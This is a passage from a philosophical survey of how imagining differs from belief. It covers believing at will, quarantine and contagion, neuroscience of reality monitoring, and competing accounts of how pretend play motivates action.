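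The most controversial consequence of the revisability view is that a conviction may guide someone's actions, serve as a premise in her reasoning and have her sincere endorsement, and still not be a belief. Helton accepts this for some kinds of religious faith, and the same issue arises for delusions. Someone who thinks that guiding action and reasoning is enough for belief will take these cases as reasons to reject one of the argument's premises.

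The ability to revise also does little by itself to distinguish belief from imagining, because imaginings can be revised too. Greg and Eric stopped imagining a bear when they saw the boulder, but they could have dropped the rules of their game and kept imagining it. Ruth's belief, by contrast, changes without any decision on her part when she sees the cat. Helton describes a related difference in what rationality requires. Someone at a dull talk may amuse herself with the thought that she is the ruler of Sweden, and rationality does not oblige her to drop it, even though she has excellent evidence against it.

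### Believing at will

Aristotle wrote that imagining "lies within our own power whenever we wish", whereas forming opinions does not. In Sinhababu's example, he can imagine that someone is juggling pineapples in front of him simply by intending to. If he intends to believe it, he will fail, unless the intention leads him to hire a pineapple juggler. Hiring one would give him *indirect* control over the belief. Few philosophers doubt that people have this kind of control, which they also use when they get themselves to believe that the light is on by switching it on. The dispute is mostly about *direct* control, the ability to believe something just by deciding to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) describes William Alston's test, in which he asked readers whether they could start believing that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered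 them $500 million.

Alston thought that human beings happen to lack the power to believe at will. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that nobody could have it, because beliefs aim at truth. A woman who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire one whether or not it was true. But to believe something is to take it to be true, so she could not, in full consciousness, regard a state as her belief while knowing that she had produced it without regard to its truth. She could therefore never know of any belief she had that she had acquired it at will. Williams thought that anyone with this power would have to know that she had it, and he doubted that she could know this if she had to believe, about every occasion when she had used it, that she had not.

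Barbara Winters replied that a person might have the power to believe at will without realising it. Jonathan Bennett invented a community, the Credamites, whose members know they have this power. Occasionally a Credamite thinks it would be good to believe something for which he has some evidence, though not enough to convince him, and he wills himself to believe it. He immediately forgets how he acquired the belief. If someone later tells him what he did, he gives up the belief unless he rejects the story. Credamites therefore know that they can will themselves to believe things, but none of them can identify a belief he still holds as one he willed.

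Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, accepts that the Credamites refute Williams's argument but defends his conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of reason for believing. Suppose a woman's life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, but she doesn't believe he is and she is a terrible liar. This gives her an excellent reason to want the belief, but no evidence about the butler. If she found evidence of his innocence convincing, she would thereby believe he was innocent, but in finding it convincing that the belief would save her life, she believes only that it would be a good belief to have. To believe at will, she would have to settle whether the butler is innocent on grounds that she doesn't take to bear on his innocence. Kieran Setiya objected that by the same reasoning nobody could form an intention at will either, and Hieronymi accepts this result.

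The obstacle that Hieronymi describes does not apply to imagining. If the woman's life depended on *imagining* that the butler was innocent, she could do it at once for that reason. Imagining that something is true doesn't involve deciding whether it is, and she needs no evidence to begin.

Some philosophers think that people can believe at will when the evidence is evenly balanced. Blake Roeber gives the example of walking towards a road sign. From far away the sign is a blur, and from two feet away it plainly reads "Exit 15". Somewhere in between, the evidence supports suspending judgement just as well as it supports believing that the sign reads "Exit 15", and Roeber argues that the walker can then choose either. Even if he is right, the walker has only those two options, and loses the choice after a few more steps. From any distance, though, the walker can imagine that the sign reads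 "Exit 15", and can imagine that it reads "Exit 50" even while standing in front of it.

However, imaginings are not always voluntary. Kind gives the example of gruesome scenes from horror films that people would rather get out of their heads. If such a scene comes to Tom while he is trying to sleep, he hasn't chosen to imagine it and may be unable to stop, but he still doesn't believe it is happening. So a state can be involuntary without being a belief. People can imagine at will what they know to be false, but they cannot believe it at will. This difference between the two capacities doesn't always show whether a particular state is an imagining or a belief.

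### Quarantine

What people imagine normally does not affect what they believe or how they act in earnest. Philosophers call this *quarantine*. *On the relation between pretense and belief* (Gendler 2003) gives the example of a child who "spills" pretend tea and does not expect the table to be really wet. The child does expect the table to be wet *in the game*. Gendler calls this *mirroring*, because the imagined effects of an imagined event resemble the effects a real one would have. People can therefore reason about what they imagine, but quarantine limits how they combine their conclusions with their beliefs. Sinhababu can imagine that he is Spider-Man while believing that Spider-Man does not exist, and he will not conclude that he himself does not exist.

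Nichols and Stich asked the students who had acted out scenes for them whether they had ever become confused and thought they were really in a restaurant. All of them said no. One student, who had told her waiter that she was allergic to pepper, explained that she had made this up. Another, who had played a waiter and pretended to cut off a diner's head with a Japanese sword, said he would never be so careless with a sword in real life. This evidence is weak, because only ten students took part, the interviews were informal, and people on camera have a motive to deny having been confused. But it is hard to doubt that people generally keep what they pretend separate from what they believe. For example, a child who "talks to Daddy" on a banana does not end up believing that he really talked to him.

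Pretence produces some beliefs, because people remember afterwards what they pretended. In an experiment that Nichols and Stich cite, Alison Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter (1991) asked three- and four-year-olds about their own earlier pretences and false beliefs. All the children got the highest possible score for recalling what they had pretended, but most of the three-year-olds could not report that they had believed something false.

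The contrast suggests that young children keep track of pretended contents separately from beliefs. A three-year-old who has learned the truth seems unable to report what she believed before, but she can still report what she pretended. Memory for actions might also explain some of the difference, since a child who pretends usually does something she can recall, but she may hold a false belief without acting on it. The experiment did not test whether pretending had changed what the children believed about anything else. Nichols and Stich explain quarantine by proposing that the mind stores imagined contents apart from beliefs.

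### Contagion

Quarantine sometimes fails, and what a person imagines changes their real attitudes or behaviour. Gendler calls this *contagion*. One of her cases concerns the bystander effect, in which people are slower to help someone in distress when they think others are present. Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, reports that Garcia and colleagues (2002) found the same effect in people who had only imagined being in a group, so the effect does not require believing that anyone else is there.

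Imagining influences belief most directly in *imagination inflation*, in which imagining an event makes people more confident that it happened to them. Psychologists explain this as a mistake about the source of a memory. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises an account by Marcia Johnson and colleagues in which memories contain no record of their source. People infer the source from cues such as the amount of sensory detail and signs of the mental work that produced the experience. Someone who imagined an event in detail may therefore later mistake the memory of imagining it for a memory of the event. She then believes what she had only imagined, but she also no longer realises that she imagined it.

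In other studies, imagining changed what people expected. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some voters to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory later thought it more probable than the others did. Gregory and colleagues (1982) asked some homeowners to imagine using a cable television service and told others only about its features. Weeks later, 47.4% of those who had imagined using the service subscribed when it was offered, compared with 19.5% of the rest. A common explanation for changes in expectation is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can bring it to mind, and imagining it once makes it easier to imagine again.

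These results are compatible with imagination being largely quarantined from belief. After imagining Carter's victory, Carroll's voters changed their estimate of how likely it was. They did not form the different belief that he had already won. The homeowners may also have noticed real advantages of cable television while they imagined using it, which would have given them an ordinary reason to subscribe. An experiment by Shidlovski, Schul and Mayo (2014) separates explicit belief from quicker reactions. Participants imagined an event and then sorted sentences by pressing keys. They responded faster when sentences about the imagined event shared a key with true sentences than when they shared one with false sentences, even though people in such experiments acknowledge that the event never took place.

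The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a much more general failure of separation. On his theory, which he traced to Spinoza, understanding a proposition begins with accepting it as true, and people can reject it only afterwards and with effort. Eric Mandelbaum applies this to imagination, arguing that the mind cannot contemplate a proposition without first believing it. If so, Tom believes for a moment that there is a burglar in the basement, and Sinhababu briefly believes in his pineapple juggler whenever he thinks of him. Quarantine would then depend on rejecting a belief the mind has already formed.

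Gilbert's theory would be a serious problem for anyone who holds that beliefs must *form* in response to evidence. Helton, who is not certain that the theory is true, avoids the problem by requiring only that people can revise their beliefs. Even if Gilbert is right, the theory does not erase the difference between believing and imagining. Tom continues his story long after rejecting the idea that there is a burglar, and what he is doing then still needs an explanation.

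Rivadulla-Duró argues that the theory also cannot explain why imagining helps people with phobias. People who are afraid of dogs have often heard and thought that dogs are harmless, but they are still afraid. In a treatment called imaginal exposure, they picture meeting a dog as vividly as they can until the fear begins to subside. They know the dog is imaginary, but over repeated sessions they become less afraid of real dogs. In some studies, their fear falls about as much as that of people who meet a real dog in treatment. The mental image seems to reduce their fear in a way that the thought that dogs are harmless did not on its own.

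Rivadulla-Duró attributes such effects to how the mind handles images. Perception has *assertoric force*: it inclines the perceiver to believe what she perceives. Philosophers usually deny that imagining has this force, but Rivadulla-Duró argues that imagining with images has an implicit form of it by default. The argument draws on a model by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, in which seen and imagined objects both appear on a single "visual buffer", and the mind identifies them by comparing their shapes with patterns in associative memory. If associative memory registers how an object looks but not where the image came from, an imagined dog that does not bite will weaken the association between dogs and fear, much as a real one would.

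This does not incline the patient to believe that a dog is in the room. Any effect on belief is less direct. Suppose that a woman often sees a neighbour digging in his garden at night and, at a friend's prompting, repeatedly pictures him burying a corpse. Later the thought of him makes her uneasy, and when his name comes up she says that he doesn't seem trustworthy. She has formed a belief about his character, but she does not believe that he buried anyone. Rivadulla-Duró suggests that people assume their associations come from experience unless they have evidence to the contrary.

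Rivadulla-Duró attributes these effects to the normal working of imagination, not to people mistaking what they imagined for something real. For several of the experiments, the only evidence for this is that the researchers reported no such mistakes, which is weaker than having tested for them. The phobia treatment is better evidence because patients know they are producing the images deliberately. It shows that quarantine can fail for fear and avoidance even when patients don't come to believe that the imagined event took place.

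### Telling imagined from perceived images

People can also confuse the two while they are still imagining. Psychologists call the process of telling whether an experience, or the memory of one, came from the world or from one's own mind *reality monitoring*. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why the brain needs it. Someone who wants to know whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it, but only by using what she has learned from perception about how objects look as they move. A second copy of the whole perceptual system just for imagining would waste resources. A copy of only the couch's image would not show how the couch looks when turned, just as a photograph of a video game does not show what will happen next. Reusing the perceptual system avoids both problems, but the same activity in it can then come from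 either the eyes or imagination.

Recordings from single neurons support the idea that the brain reuses this system. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, discuss Wadia and colleagues' study of the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Imagery and perception shared 40% of the neurons, and Fleming and Dijkstra think this figure probably underestimates the overlap. The activity still differed enough that a computer program could learn to tell from a small number of neurons whether a person was seeing an object or imagining it.

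In 1910 the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects, such as a banana, on a blank screen, and then secretly projected faint pictures of them onto it. Her subjects did not report seeing anything, and said only that the banana they were imagining had changed size or position. Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Quanta Magazine (2023) reports that some researchers tested each person many times, so participants could guess the purpose and adjust their answers.

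Dijkstra and Fleming's *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023) avoided this problem by giving each person only one critical trial. More than 600 people took part online, according to Neuroscience News' *Reality or Illusion?*. They imagined a pattern of stripes while they looked at flickering visual noise, and rated how vivid the image was. On the last trial, without warning, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were barely detectable, running in the imagined direction or at right angles to it. The researchers then asked whether the stripes had been real or imagined. The more vivid the experience, the more likely people were to say that the stripes were real. This suggests that the brain adds imagined and perceived signals and treats the result as real if it is strong enough.

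Dijkstra and colleagues looked for this signal in a 2025 brain-imaging study in *Neuron*, which Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes. Participants in a scanner imagined stripes sloping left or right and said whether a screen showed real stripes, which it did half the time. They were more likely to report seeing stripes when they imagined the same pattern they were looking for, even if the screen showed none. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, predicted whether people judged the stripes to be real. The researchers think that another region, the anterior insula, checks whether this activity exceeds a threshold. They have not yet shown that the activity *causes* the judgement, which they plan to test by stimulating the fusiform gyrus.

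The brain probably uses other cues besides strength. Imagining usually involves deliberate control, so the brain could also use signs of that control to identify an image as its own. Dijkstra and colleagues point out that neither cue is decisive, because some images arise unbidden and people also exert control in perception when they direct their attention. Plausibility may matter too. Dijkstra remarks that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will probably still not think it is real.

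These experiments test whether people can tell where an image came from, not whether they believe what it shows. Ruth and Tom may both picture a man beside the boiler. Neither of them sees him, so a brain that monitored reality perfectly would classify both images as imagined, but Ruth believes that he is there and Tom does not. An experience can also feel real to someone who knows that it isn't, as in lucid dreaming, an example given by Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*. And a reader who imagines that elves live forever, without picturing anything, has no image whose source the brain could misjudge. The participants who took imagined stripes for real ones did form a false belief about the screen, but they did so by mistaking an image for a perception and then believing what they thought they saw.

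## Guidance of action and the case of pretend play

Ruth believes there is a burglar in the basement, so she reaches for the phone, while Tom only imagines one and doesn't reach for it. This suggests defining belief as a state that guides what a person does, without mentioning truth or evidence. Pretend play is the main difficulty for this definition, because children at play act on things they only imagine. A child who imagines that a lump of mud is a pie may shape it, "bake" it and lift it to her mouth.

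### The motivational view and Velleman's argument

On the *motivational view*, a state is a belief if it disposes a person to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if its content were true. Suppose Ruth wants to be safe and is in a state with the content that there is a burglar. The state disposes her to call the police, which would make her safer if there were a burglar, so it is a belief. O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, adds that the state must have this effect by itself, given what the person wants. This condition excludes perceptions. Seeing a burglar would also dispose Ruth to call, but only by making her believe that he was there.

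Velleman attacked the motivational view in the same 2000 essay in which he argued that belief aims at truth. O'Brien sets out Velleman's general argument in five steps.

1. People regard a proposition as true when they believe it, but also when they suppose or imagine it.
2. Anyone who regards a proposition as true is thereby disposed to behave as if it were true.
3. So states other than belief can dispose someone to behave as if a proposition were true.
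4. Believing a proposition also disposes someone to behave as if it were true.
5. So beliefs and other states can share the same motivational role.

If step 5 is right, a state's effect on action cannot be what makes it a belief. Velleman concluded that belief and imagining must differ in how the mind forms and revises them, which is why he needed the idea that belief aims at truth.

He also argued for step 5 directly, from examples. In one, a child pretends to be an elephant, with his arm as the trunk and a chair as a pail of water. He imagines weighing a ton and having floppy ears, and waits to see what he feels inclined to do, rather than planning how to look like an elephant. The thought that moves him towards the chair is "Here is a pail of water". Velleman thinks that a child guided by thoughts about how to act *as if* the chair were a pail would be too calculating to be really playing.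 The child also has a "mock-desire" to drink. Together, the imagining and the mock-desire move him as a belief and a desire would move someone who had found real water.

The mud pies are a good test of this account. Robert Gordon and John Barker (1994) used the example of children who pretend that gobs of mud are pies and reason from that premise using their beliefs. Nichols and Stich point to two facts about such children that a theory of pretence should explain. A child who is full after a large meal may still pretend to eat the pies. And a hungry child won't really eat them, although she presumably would if she believed they were pies.

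Velleman can explain the full child's behaviour by saying that she has a mock-desire for pie. For the hungry child, he says that imagining and believing dispose people to act in the same way when other things are equal, but that imaginings usually come with "countervailing beliefs", such as the belief that this is mud. As people grow up, they also learn to hold back from acting on unrealistic thoughts.

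Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, reply that it is no accident that such beliefs accompany imaginings. A child can easily imagine that something is a pie while knowing that it is mud, and this knowledge stops her from biting it even when she is hungry. The same knowledge would normally keep her from believing that it is a pie. They suggest that imagining it even requires believing that it isn't a pie. This fits the mud pies, but it can't be true of imagining in general, since the child at Leslie's tea party both believes and imagines that the same cup is empty. Glüer and Wikforss also doubt that learned inhibition explains much, because children who are first learning to pretend, at fifteen months, already show that they know it is pretence when they treat a piece of cloth as a pillow.

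### A real desire and a conditional belief

Nichols and Stich explain pretence without giving imagining any direct influence on action. On their account, someone who pretends that p has a real desire to behave roughly as she would if p were the case, or as some character or object would in the imagined situation. To satisfy this desire she needs to know what would happen in that situation. She works this out in the Possible World Box, their store for imagined representations, and comes to have a conditional belief of this kind:

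*If p were true, then q₁, q₂, … and qₙ would (or might) be true as well.*

Here p is the starting premise of the pretence and the q's are whatever else she imagines. The conditional belief and the desire produce the behaviour in the ordinary way. Someone who saw a friend walking jerkily and saying "Chugga chugga, choo choo" and wanted to copy him would also act on a belief and a desire. Pretending to be a train differs only in where the belief comes from.

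The pretender wants to behave in a way that is similar, but not identical, to how someone would behave in the imagined situation, and how similar depends on her other desires. Nichols and Stich asked students to act out hearing a noise in the basement, and one of them reached for the telephone in the lab. They write in one place that she dialled 911 but took precautions so that the call would not go through, and in another that she touched the keys without pressing them. In both versions, she wanted to act like someone with a burglar in the house but did not want the police to come.

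This account can explain the mud pie example. The child who is full wants to behave like someone eating pies, which doesn't require being hungry. The hungry child wants this too, but she also doesn't want a mouthful of mud, so she stops short of biting. The account also covers pretending to be something that has no desires to act on. One student played a dead cat by holding her arms up stiffly, as if in rigor mortis, and she could have done so because she wanted to look like a dead cat.

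If Nichols and Stich are right, a belief guides the pretender, so pretend play is not a counterexample to the motivational view. Van Leeuwen (2011), in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, objects that their account requires beliefs people don't have. He once saw two improvising actors, supposed to be fighting a duel, mount imaginary pterodactyls and joust. Neither can have believed that if he were in a duel, he would mount a pterodactyl. Similarly, a student with a bad mark may pretend to shoot her professor without believing that she would ever do so.

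Van Leeuwen also objects that pretenders can choose what to pretend. Someone pretending to be a doctor can decide whether to perform an operation or refuse. If the pretence requires the belief that a doctor in her position *would* operate, then by choosing what to pretend she would also be choosing what to believe, with no evidence either way. Nichols and Stich can partly answer this, because their formula allows "might" as well as "would". The pretender can believe that she might operate and that she might refuse, and then act out whichever she prefers. They could also add detail to the premise. An actor may have no view about what he would do in a duel, but he can easily work out what he would do if he were in a duel and riding a pterodactyl. This makes the conditional beliefs believable, but more of the explanation then depends on whatever makes the actor think of pterodactyls.

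Pretence inside pretence is harder to explain. In *Rebel Without a Cause*, James Dean and Natalie Wood play high-school students who pretend to be a married couple looking at a house. Another example is a man who pretends to be a child pretending to be a dinosaur. On Nichols and Stich's account, he would need to believe that, if he were a child, he would hunt if he were a dinosaur, and Van Leeuwen cannot make sense of such a belief. A belief that a child would *pretend* to be a hunting dinosaur would be easy to understand, but Nichols and Stich want their account to work without the concept of pretending, because they think young children can pretend before they have any beliefs about pretence.

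### Whether imagining plays the same role

O'Brien agrees with Velleman that the child acts on his imaginings but denies that they motivate him as beliefs would. A child can daydream about being an elephant on the plains of Africa without moving. To start pretending, he must also want to act out what he imagines. O'Brien does not think this makes the child calculating or detached, because the child wants to let his imaginings guide him.

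He also has to connect what he imagines to his surroundings. Imagining an elephant that lowers its trunk into a pail will not make him hang his arm over a chair. He must let his arm count as the trunk and the chair as the pail, and he must believe that he has an arm and that the chair is within reach. O'Brien concludes that imaginings can lead people to act only with the help of beliefs, so the two cannot have the same role.

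Velleman could answer that the relevant imaginings are already about real things, since the child imagines *of his own arm* that it is a trunk. O'Brien replies that if she came to believe that she, Lucy O'Brien, was an elephant, she would probably try to resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed. Imagining it gives her no motive to do any of these things. She also doubts that the child regards it as *true* that his arm is a trunk. He may just see his arm as a trunk, the way people see a cloud as a camel.

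Imaginings depend on beliefs to guide action, but beliefs also depend on other beliefs. Ruth's belief that there is a burglar would not lead her to pick up the phone unless she also believed that the phone worked. O'Brien's point holds only because imaginings cannot guide a movement without beliefs about the real surroundings, while beliefs can guide action without imaginings. Ruth can call the police without imagining anything.

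O'Brien argues that Velleman's general argument fails because the phrase "behave as if p were true" is ambiguous. It can mean behaving as people do when they take p to be true, as Ruth does, or behaving *merely* as if p were true, as the student with the telephone did. If the phrase has the first meaning throughout, step 2 is false, because imagining doesn't dispose people to behave in that way. If it has the second, step 4 is false, because beliefs don't dispose people merely to behave as if p were true. If the meaning changes between steps, step 5 doesn't follow. A child who eats a real pie and a child who only lifts mud to her lips both behave "as if" they had a pie, the former in the first sense and the latter in the second.

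O'Brien still does not accept the motivational view, because some creature might have states that produce successful behaviour when accurate but are too primitive to count as regarding anything as true. Such states would have the motivational role of belief without being beliefs.

### Beliefs settle when imaginings may guide action

In *The Motivational Role of Belief*, Van Leeuwen agrees with Velleman that the usual description of how beliefs motivate sometimes fits imaginings too, and he considers this important. But he thinks Velleman draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the description is incomplete and a fuller one would distinguish beliefs from imaginings.

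To show that the effects of belief and imagining differ overall, he describes Josh, whose uncle has left him one of two houses. One is by the sea and good for parties, and the other is inland and full of rats. Whichever house Josh inherits, he daydreams that he got the other, so what he believes in one case is what he imagines in the other. Josh looks for deals on grills and surfboards if he inherits the house by the sea, and for an exterminator if he inherits the one inland. Since everything else is the same, the difference in what Josh does must come from which contents he believes and which he only imagines.

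The fuller description builds on Michael Bratman's idea that people can take something for granted in a particular context without believing it. A builder who is drawing up a budget may assume that he won't get good prices on materials, even though he suspects that he will. He acts on the assumption while budgeting but not in casual conversation. Van Leeuwen holds that imaginings are similar, because they guide action only in certain settings, such as a game of make-believe. Beliefs are their "practical ground", which involves three things:

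- Beliefs can guide action in any setting, while imaginings can do so only in some.
- A person's beliefs represent which setting she is in.
- When she chooses to act on what she imagines, she makes this choice on the basis of her beliefs.

Van Leeuwen illustrates this with a game from his childhood. He and his friend Chris were pretending to be heroes in a magical kingdom, and he was stabbing an imaginary monster with a stick when Chris called out from a muddy field that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. "No, I'm really stuck," said Chris, and Van Leeuwen forgot about the monsters and went to pull him out. He had believed all along that they were two boys in a field. Once he also believed that Chris's trouble wasn't part of the game, his imaginings stopped guiding his actions.

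A child could not represent her setting by imagination alone. If she only imagined that she was playing a game, that imagining would itself guide her only in some settings, so she would need a further state to represent those settings, and so on without end. Beliefs about her setting would stop the regress, because they can guide her wherever she is.

Van Leeuwen can easily explain why the hungry child doesn't eat the mud pie. She imagines that the mud is pie because she believes that she is playing, but her belief that it is mud stays active during the game and stops her from biting. Van Leeuwen finds support in an experiment by Claire Golomb and Regina Kuersten (1996), in which children and adults made "cookies" out of playdough. When an adult took a real bite, the children were typically surprised, which shows that they still knew what the cookies were made of while they played. But the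 experiment doesn't show whether children's imaginings guide their actions directly, and Nichols and Stich would also expect the children to be surprised.

The full child's pretending to eat is harder to explain. In Van Leeuwen's example of a person who stabs a pillow with a ruler, the person imagines that the pillow is a monster and wants to kill the monster. The full child, however, has no desire to eat pie. But in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, Van Leeuwen allows for another kind of pretence, in which people want to copy what they picture, as when a charades player thinks of a bird and flaps her arms. The full child could be copying an image of someone eating. She would then have much the same desire as Nichols and Stich describe, but an image would guide her instead of a conditional belief.

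Images can guide serious action too, as with the armchair in the dark. When Van Leeuwen met a skunk while jogging, he pictured how far its spray would reach and ran around it. Almost the same images could have guided him if he had only been pretending there was a skunk, but he would not have believed the skunk was real.

### Imaginary desires

Another explanation of the full child's behaviour is that she has an imaginary desire, a state that relates to desire as imagining relates to belief. Gregory Currie based his argument for such states on a theory of how people understand each other. If Tom works out what Ruth will do by simulating her state of mind, he needs something to stand in for her desires as well as her beliefs. Currie and Ravenscroft later called these states "desire-like imaginings" and suggested that they also motivate pretence.

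Doggett and Egan (2007), in *Wanting Things You Don't Want*, propose desire-like imaginative states that they call "i-desires". In one of their examples, a person playing at bank robbers points a finger like a gun and says, "Stick 'em up!" She doesn't believe that she is a robber, and she need not want to rob anyone. On their account, her imagining and an i-desire for the money would move her in the way that a belief and a desire move a real robber. In another of their examples, as Glüer and Wikforss describe it, someone who pretends to be a cat needs no particular beliefs about how cats behave, because imagining being a cat moves her directly. Doggett and Egan think that this also explains how children can lose themselves in a game. Their account is also appealing because it is economical, since they use the same i-desires to explain why people respond emotionally to what they imagine.

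The full child then has an i-desire to eat pie, which she can have without being hungry. The hungry child is harder to explain. Nichols and Stich object that if an imaginary desire to eat pie works like a real one, and the child imagines that the mud is pie, she should really eat it. A defender could reply that her real desire not to eat mud is stronger. This seems fair, since Nichols and Stich appeal to the same desire. But if real desires have to limit what the child does, perhaps a real desire to play could also make her start pretending. Nichols and Stich also object that nobody can take on the desires of a dead cat, because it has none. Someone playing a dead cat would need an i-desire that belongs to no character in the game.

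Kind (2016), in *Desire-Like Imagination*, asks whether imagination has a counterpart of desire, or "i-desire". Kind and Shannon Spaulding both think that it doesn't, and that i-desires are poorly motivated and superfluous. Kind holds that someone watching *Romeo and Juliet* who wants Juliet to survive has an ordinary desire that she survive. If ordinary desires can be about imaginary people, a child's wish to feed her doll some pie need not be an i-desire. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that the reasons for distinguishing imagining from belief are also reasons, at least at first sight, for distinguishing i-desire from desire. The strength of this reply depends on how close the parallel is. A child who knows that mud is mud and imagines that it is pie plainly believes one thing and imagines another. It is less clear that a child who is full and pretends to eat must have two attitudes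 to eating, because she could simply want to pretend to eat and not want to eat.

Van Leeuwen argues that i-desires cannot explain everything Doggett and Egan use them to explain. Limburger cheese disgusts him even when he only imagines eating it, but he can still pretend to eat a plateful. Doggett and Egan would need an i-desire to eat the cheese to explain his pretending, and an i-desire not to eat it to explain his disgust. They would then have to say why the first i-desire produces the behaviour and the second produces the disgust, rather than the reverse. Van Leeuwen notes that Eric Funkhouser and Shannon Spaulding made similar criticisms in 2009.

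Van Leeuwen adds that a sharp division between real and imaginary motives doesn't fit behaviour that is only partly pretence. Two friends at a swimming pool watch other people dive and hold up their fingers to score each dive, partly giving their own opinions and partly playing at being judges. If they put on polo shirts and held up placards, it would be full pretence, and if they just said "good dive", it would be no pretence at all. Van Leeuwen thinks there is a continuum between these cases, whereas a theory with one pair of states for serious action and another for pretence has to draw a line between the two. A defender of i-desires could answer that real and imaginary motives may combine in one action.

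### Superstition, ritual and the conditions for acting

People also seem to act on their imaginings outside games. Ichino (2019), in *Imagination and Belief in Action*, lists many possible cases, including superstitions, rituals and symbolic acts. A football fan shouts encouragement at the players on her television without believing that they can hear her. A superstitious person knocks on wood for luck. On Ichino's view, she only imagines that this will help, and acts on the imagining together with a real desire for good luck. The football fan is the more convincing example, because she would readily admit that the players can't hear her. Some philosophers would say that the superstitious person does believe in knocking on wood, although the belief hardly responds to evidence. Ichino grants that her explanations are disputed, and her main conclusion is conditional on people acting on imaginings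 in this way.

Ichino concludes that imagining and belief have the same power to motivate. Most critics of Velleman object that daydreams usually lead to no action, but Ichino points out that many beliefs don't either. To show a difference in motivating power, critics would need a case where something stops an imagining from leading to action but would not stop a belief with the same content. Ichino thinks there are no such cases, and describes two conditions that can stop both imaginings and beliefs from leading to action.

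Whether a person acts on what she imagines depends partly on what she thinks about her own state. Ichino daydreams that she is the Duchess of Cambridge on her wedding day, but she doesn't send for the chauffeur because she believes she is only imagining it and doesn't want to act on it. Beliefs can fail to motivate for the same reasons. Gloria has plenty of evidence that Ben is unfaithful, and she believes he is, but he persuades her that this belief is only a jealous fantasy. If someone asks her about the relationship, she may sincerely deny that anything is wrong. Likewise, a child playing a cat who answers every question with a meow still believes she can talk, but for now she doesn't want to act on that belief.

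The other condition is practical detail. A real bride believes she can be on time if she books a cab for eleven, whereas the daydream contains nothing about cabs. Even someone who believed that today was her wedding day wouldn't reach the church if she had no idea how to get there.

Ichino uses the freedom people have in imagining to explain why superstitious behaviour is often inconsistent. Her grandmother refuses to travel on Friday the 13th but doesn't warn Ichino against it. If the grandmother believed that travelling that day was dangerous, she would conclude that it was dangerous for her granddaughter too. Someone who only imagines the danger doesn't have to draw that conclusion. For Ichino, the two states differ in how they respond to evidence and lead to further thoughts, not in their power to motivate. She concludes that sensitivity to evidence separates belief from imagining.

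If Ichino is right about superstition, Van Leeuwen's account has a problem, because knocking on wood doesn't seem to take place in a game. Van Leeuwen discusses a similar case, a woman he saw on a train in New York who turned a page of her magazine, found a picture of Sean Connery and kissed it. He suggests that she had briefly set up a make-believe, since she knew it was a picture and stopped within two seconds. This explanation is plausible for the kiss but harder to believe for the grandmother, who rearranges her travel and may never think of her superstition as make-believe.

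The mud pies, however, reveal a weakness in Ichino's argument. She can say that the hungry child doesn't bite because the child believes she is only imagining the pie and doesn't want to act on what she imagines by eating. According to Ichino, the same belief and desire could also stop a child who believed the mud was pie. But that child would have to believe it was pie while also believing that she didn't believe it. Ichino admits that such cases can be improbable but replies that they are still possible. That may be enough to show that imagining and belief would have the same effects if everything else were equal. But functional role depends on what a state *typically* causes, and in ordinary life, where other things are not equal, a child who believes mud is pie typically eats it, whereas a child who imagines it is pie typically doesn't.

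### Belief-mediation and feelings of certainty

A 2026 conference paper, *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action*, argues that nobody has yet shown that imagining motivates action in the way belief does. The obstacle is the objection that imaginings lead to action only with the help of beliefs, which the paper calls "Belief-mediation" and credits to O'Brien and Susanna Schellenberg. Schellenberg argued in 2013 that a pretender needs beliefs about what she is imagining and about how it relates to her surroundings. These beliefs let her choose a movement as the way to continue the game, which makes the movement an intentional action.

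The paper finds the same problem in the accounts of Van Leeuwen and Ichino. Mental images may guide a pretender's arm, but a person can daydream about Spain in rich detail without moving, so images don't explain why the pretender starts to act. In Ichino's account, beliefs about the imagining help determine whether it leads to action. The paper concludes that these beliefs motivate the action, and that Ichino has reintroduced Belief-mediation. This is a little unfair to Ichino, who uses such beliefs mainly to explain why an imagining *fails* to motivate, and who thinks that beliefs can fail in the same way.

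The paper's own proposal draws on the philosopher Joëlle Proust, who argued in 2013 that people evaluate their own thinking partly through feelings, such as certainty, and not only through beliefs about it. A person who wants something represents a way of getting it, and she is motivated to act if she feels certain enough that it will work. Beliefs about means and ends normally come with this feeling. But an imagined way of acting can also feel right to someone who doesn't believe it is, and the paper claims that it then motivates her just as a belief does.

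Other people can strengthen or weaken the feeling. If someone is drawing her dog Charlie so that a friend will recognise him, and the friend frowns, she may change the drawing even though she still believes it is accurate, because she no longer feels certain that it will work. A child who lifts her arm like a trunk may believe that real elephants move quite differently, but if her playmates go along with it, the gesture feels more and more like the right way to be an elephant. According to the paper, this explains why imaginings motivate action so readily in shared pretence and so seldom in daydreams.

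The proposal fits the full child well. Lifting the mud to her lips feels like the right way to eat a pie in this game, especially if a friend says how good it smells. But the paper reports no experiment in which feelings of certainty predict how children pretend. The proposal also has to stretch the idea of social action to cover children who play alone, by saying that they communicate with themselves as if with someone else. The hungry child needs more than the feeling that her gesture is right. To stop before she bites, she must distinguish what counts as eating in the game from what would fill her stomach, and she does this by knowing that the pie is mud.

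## The single-code hypothesis

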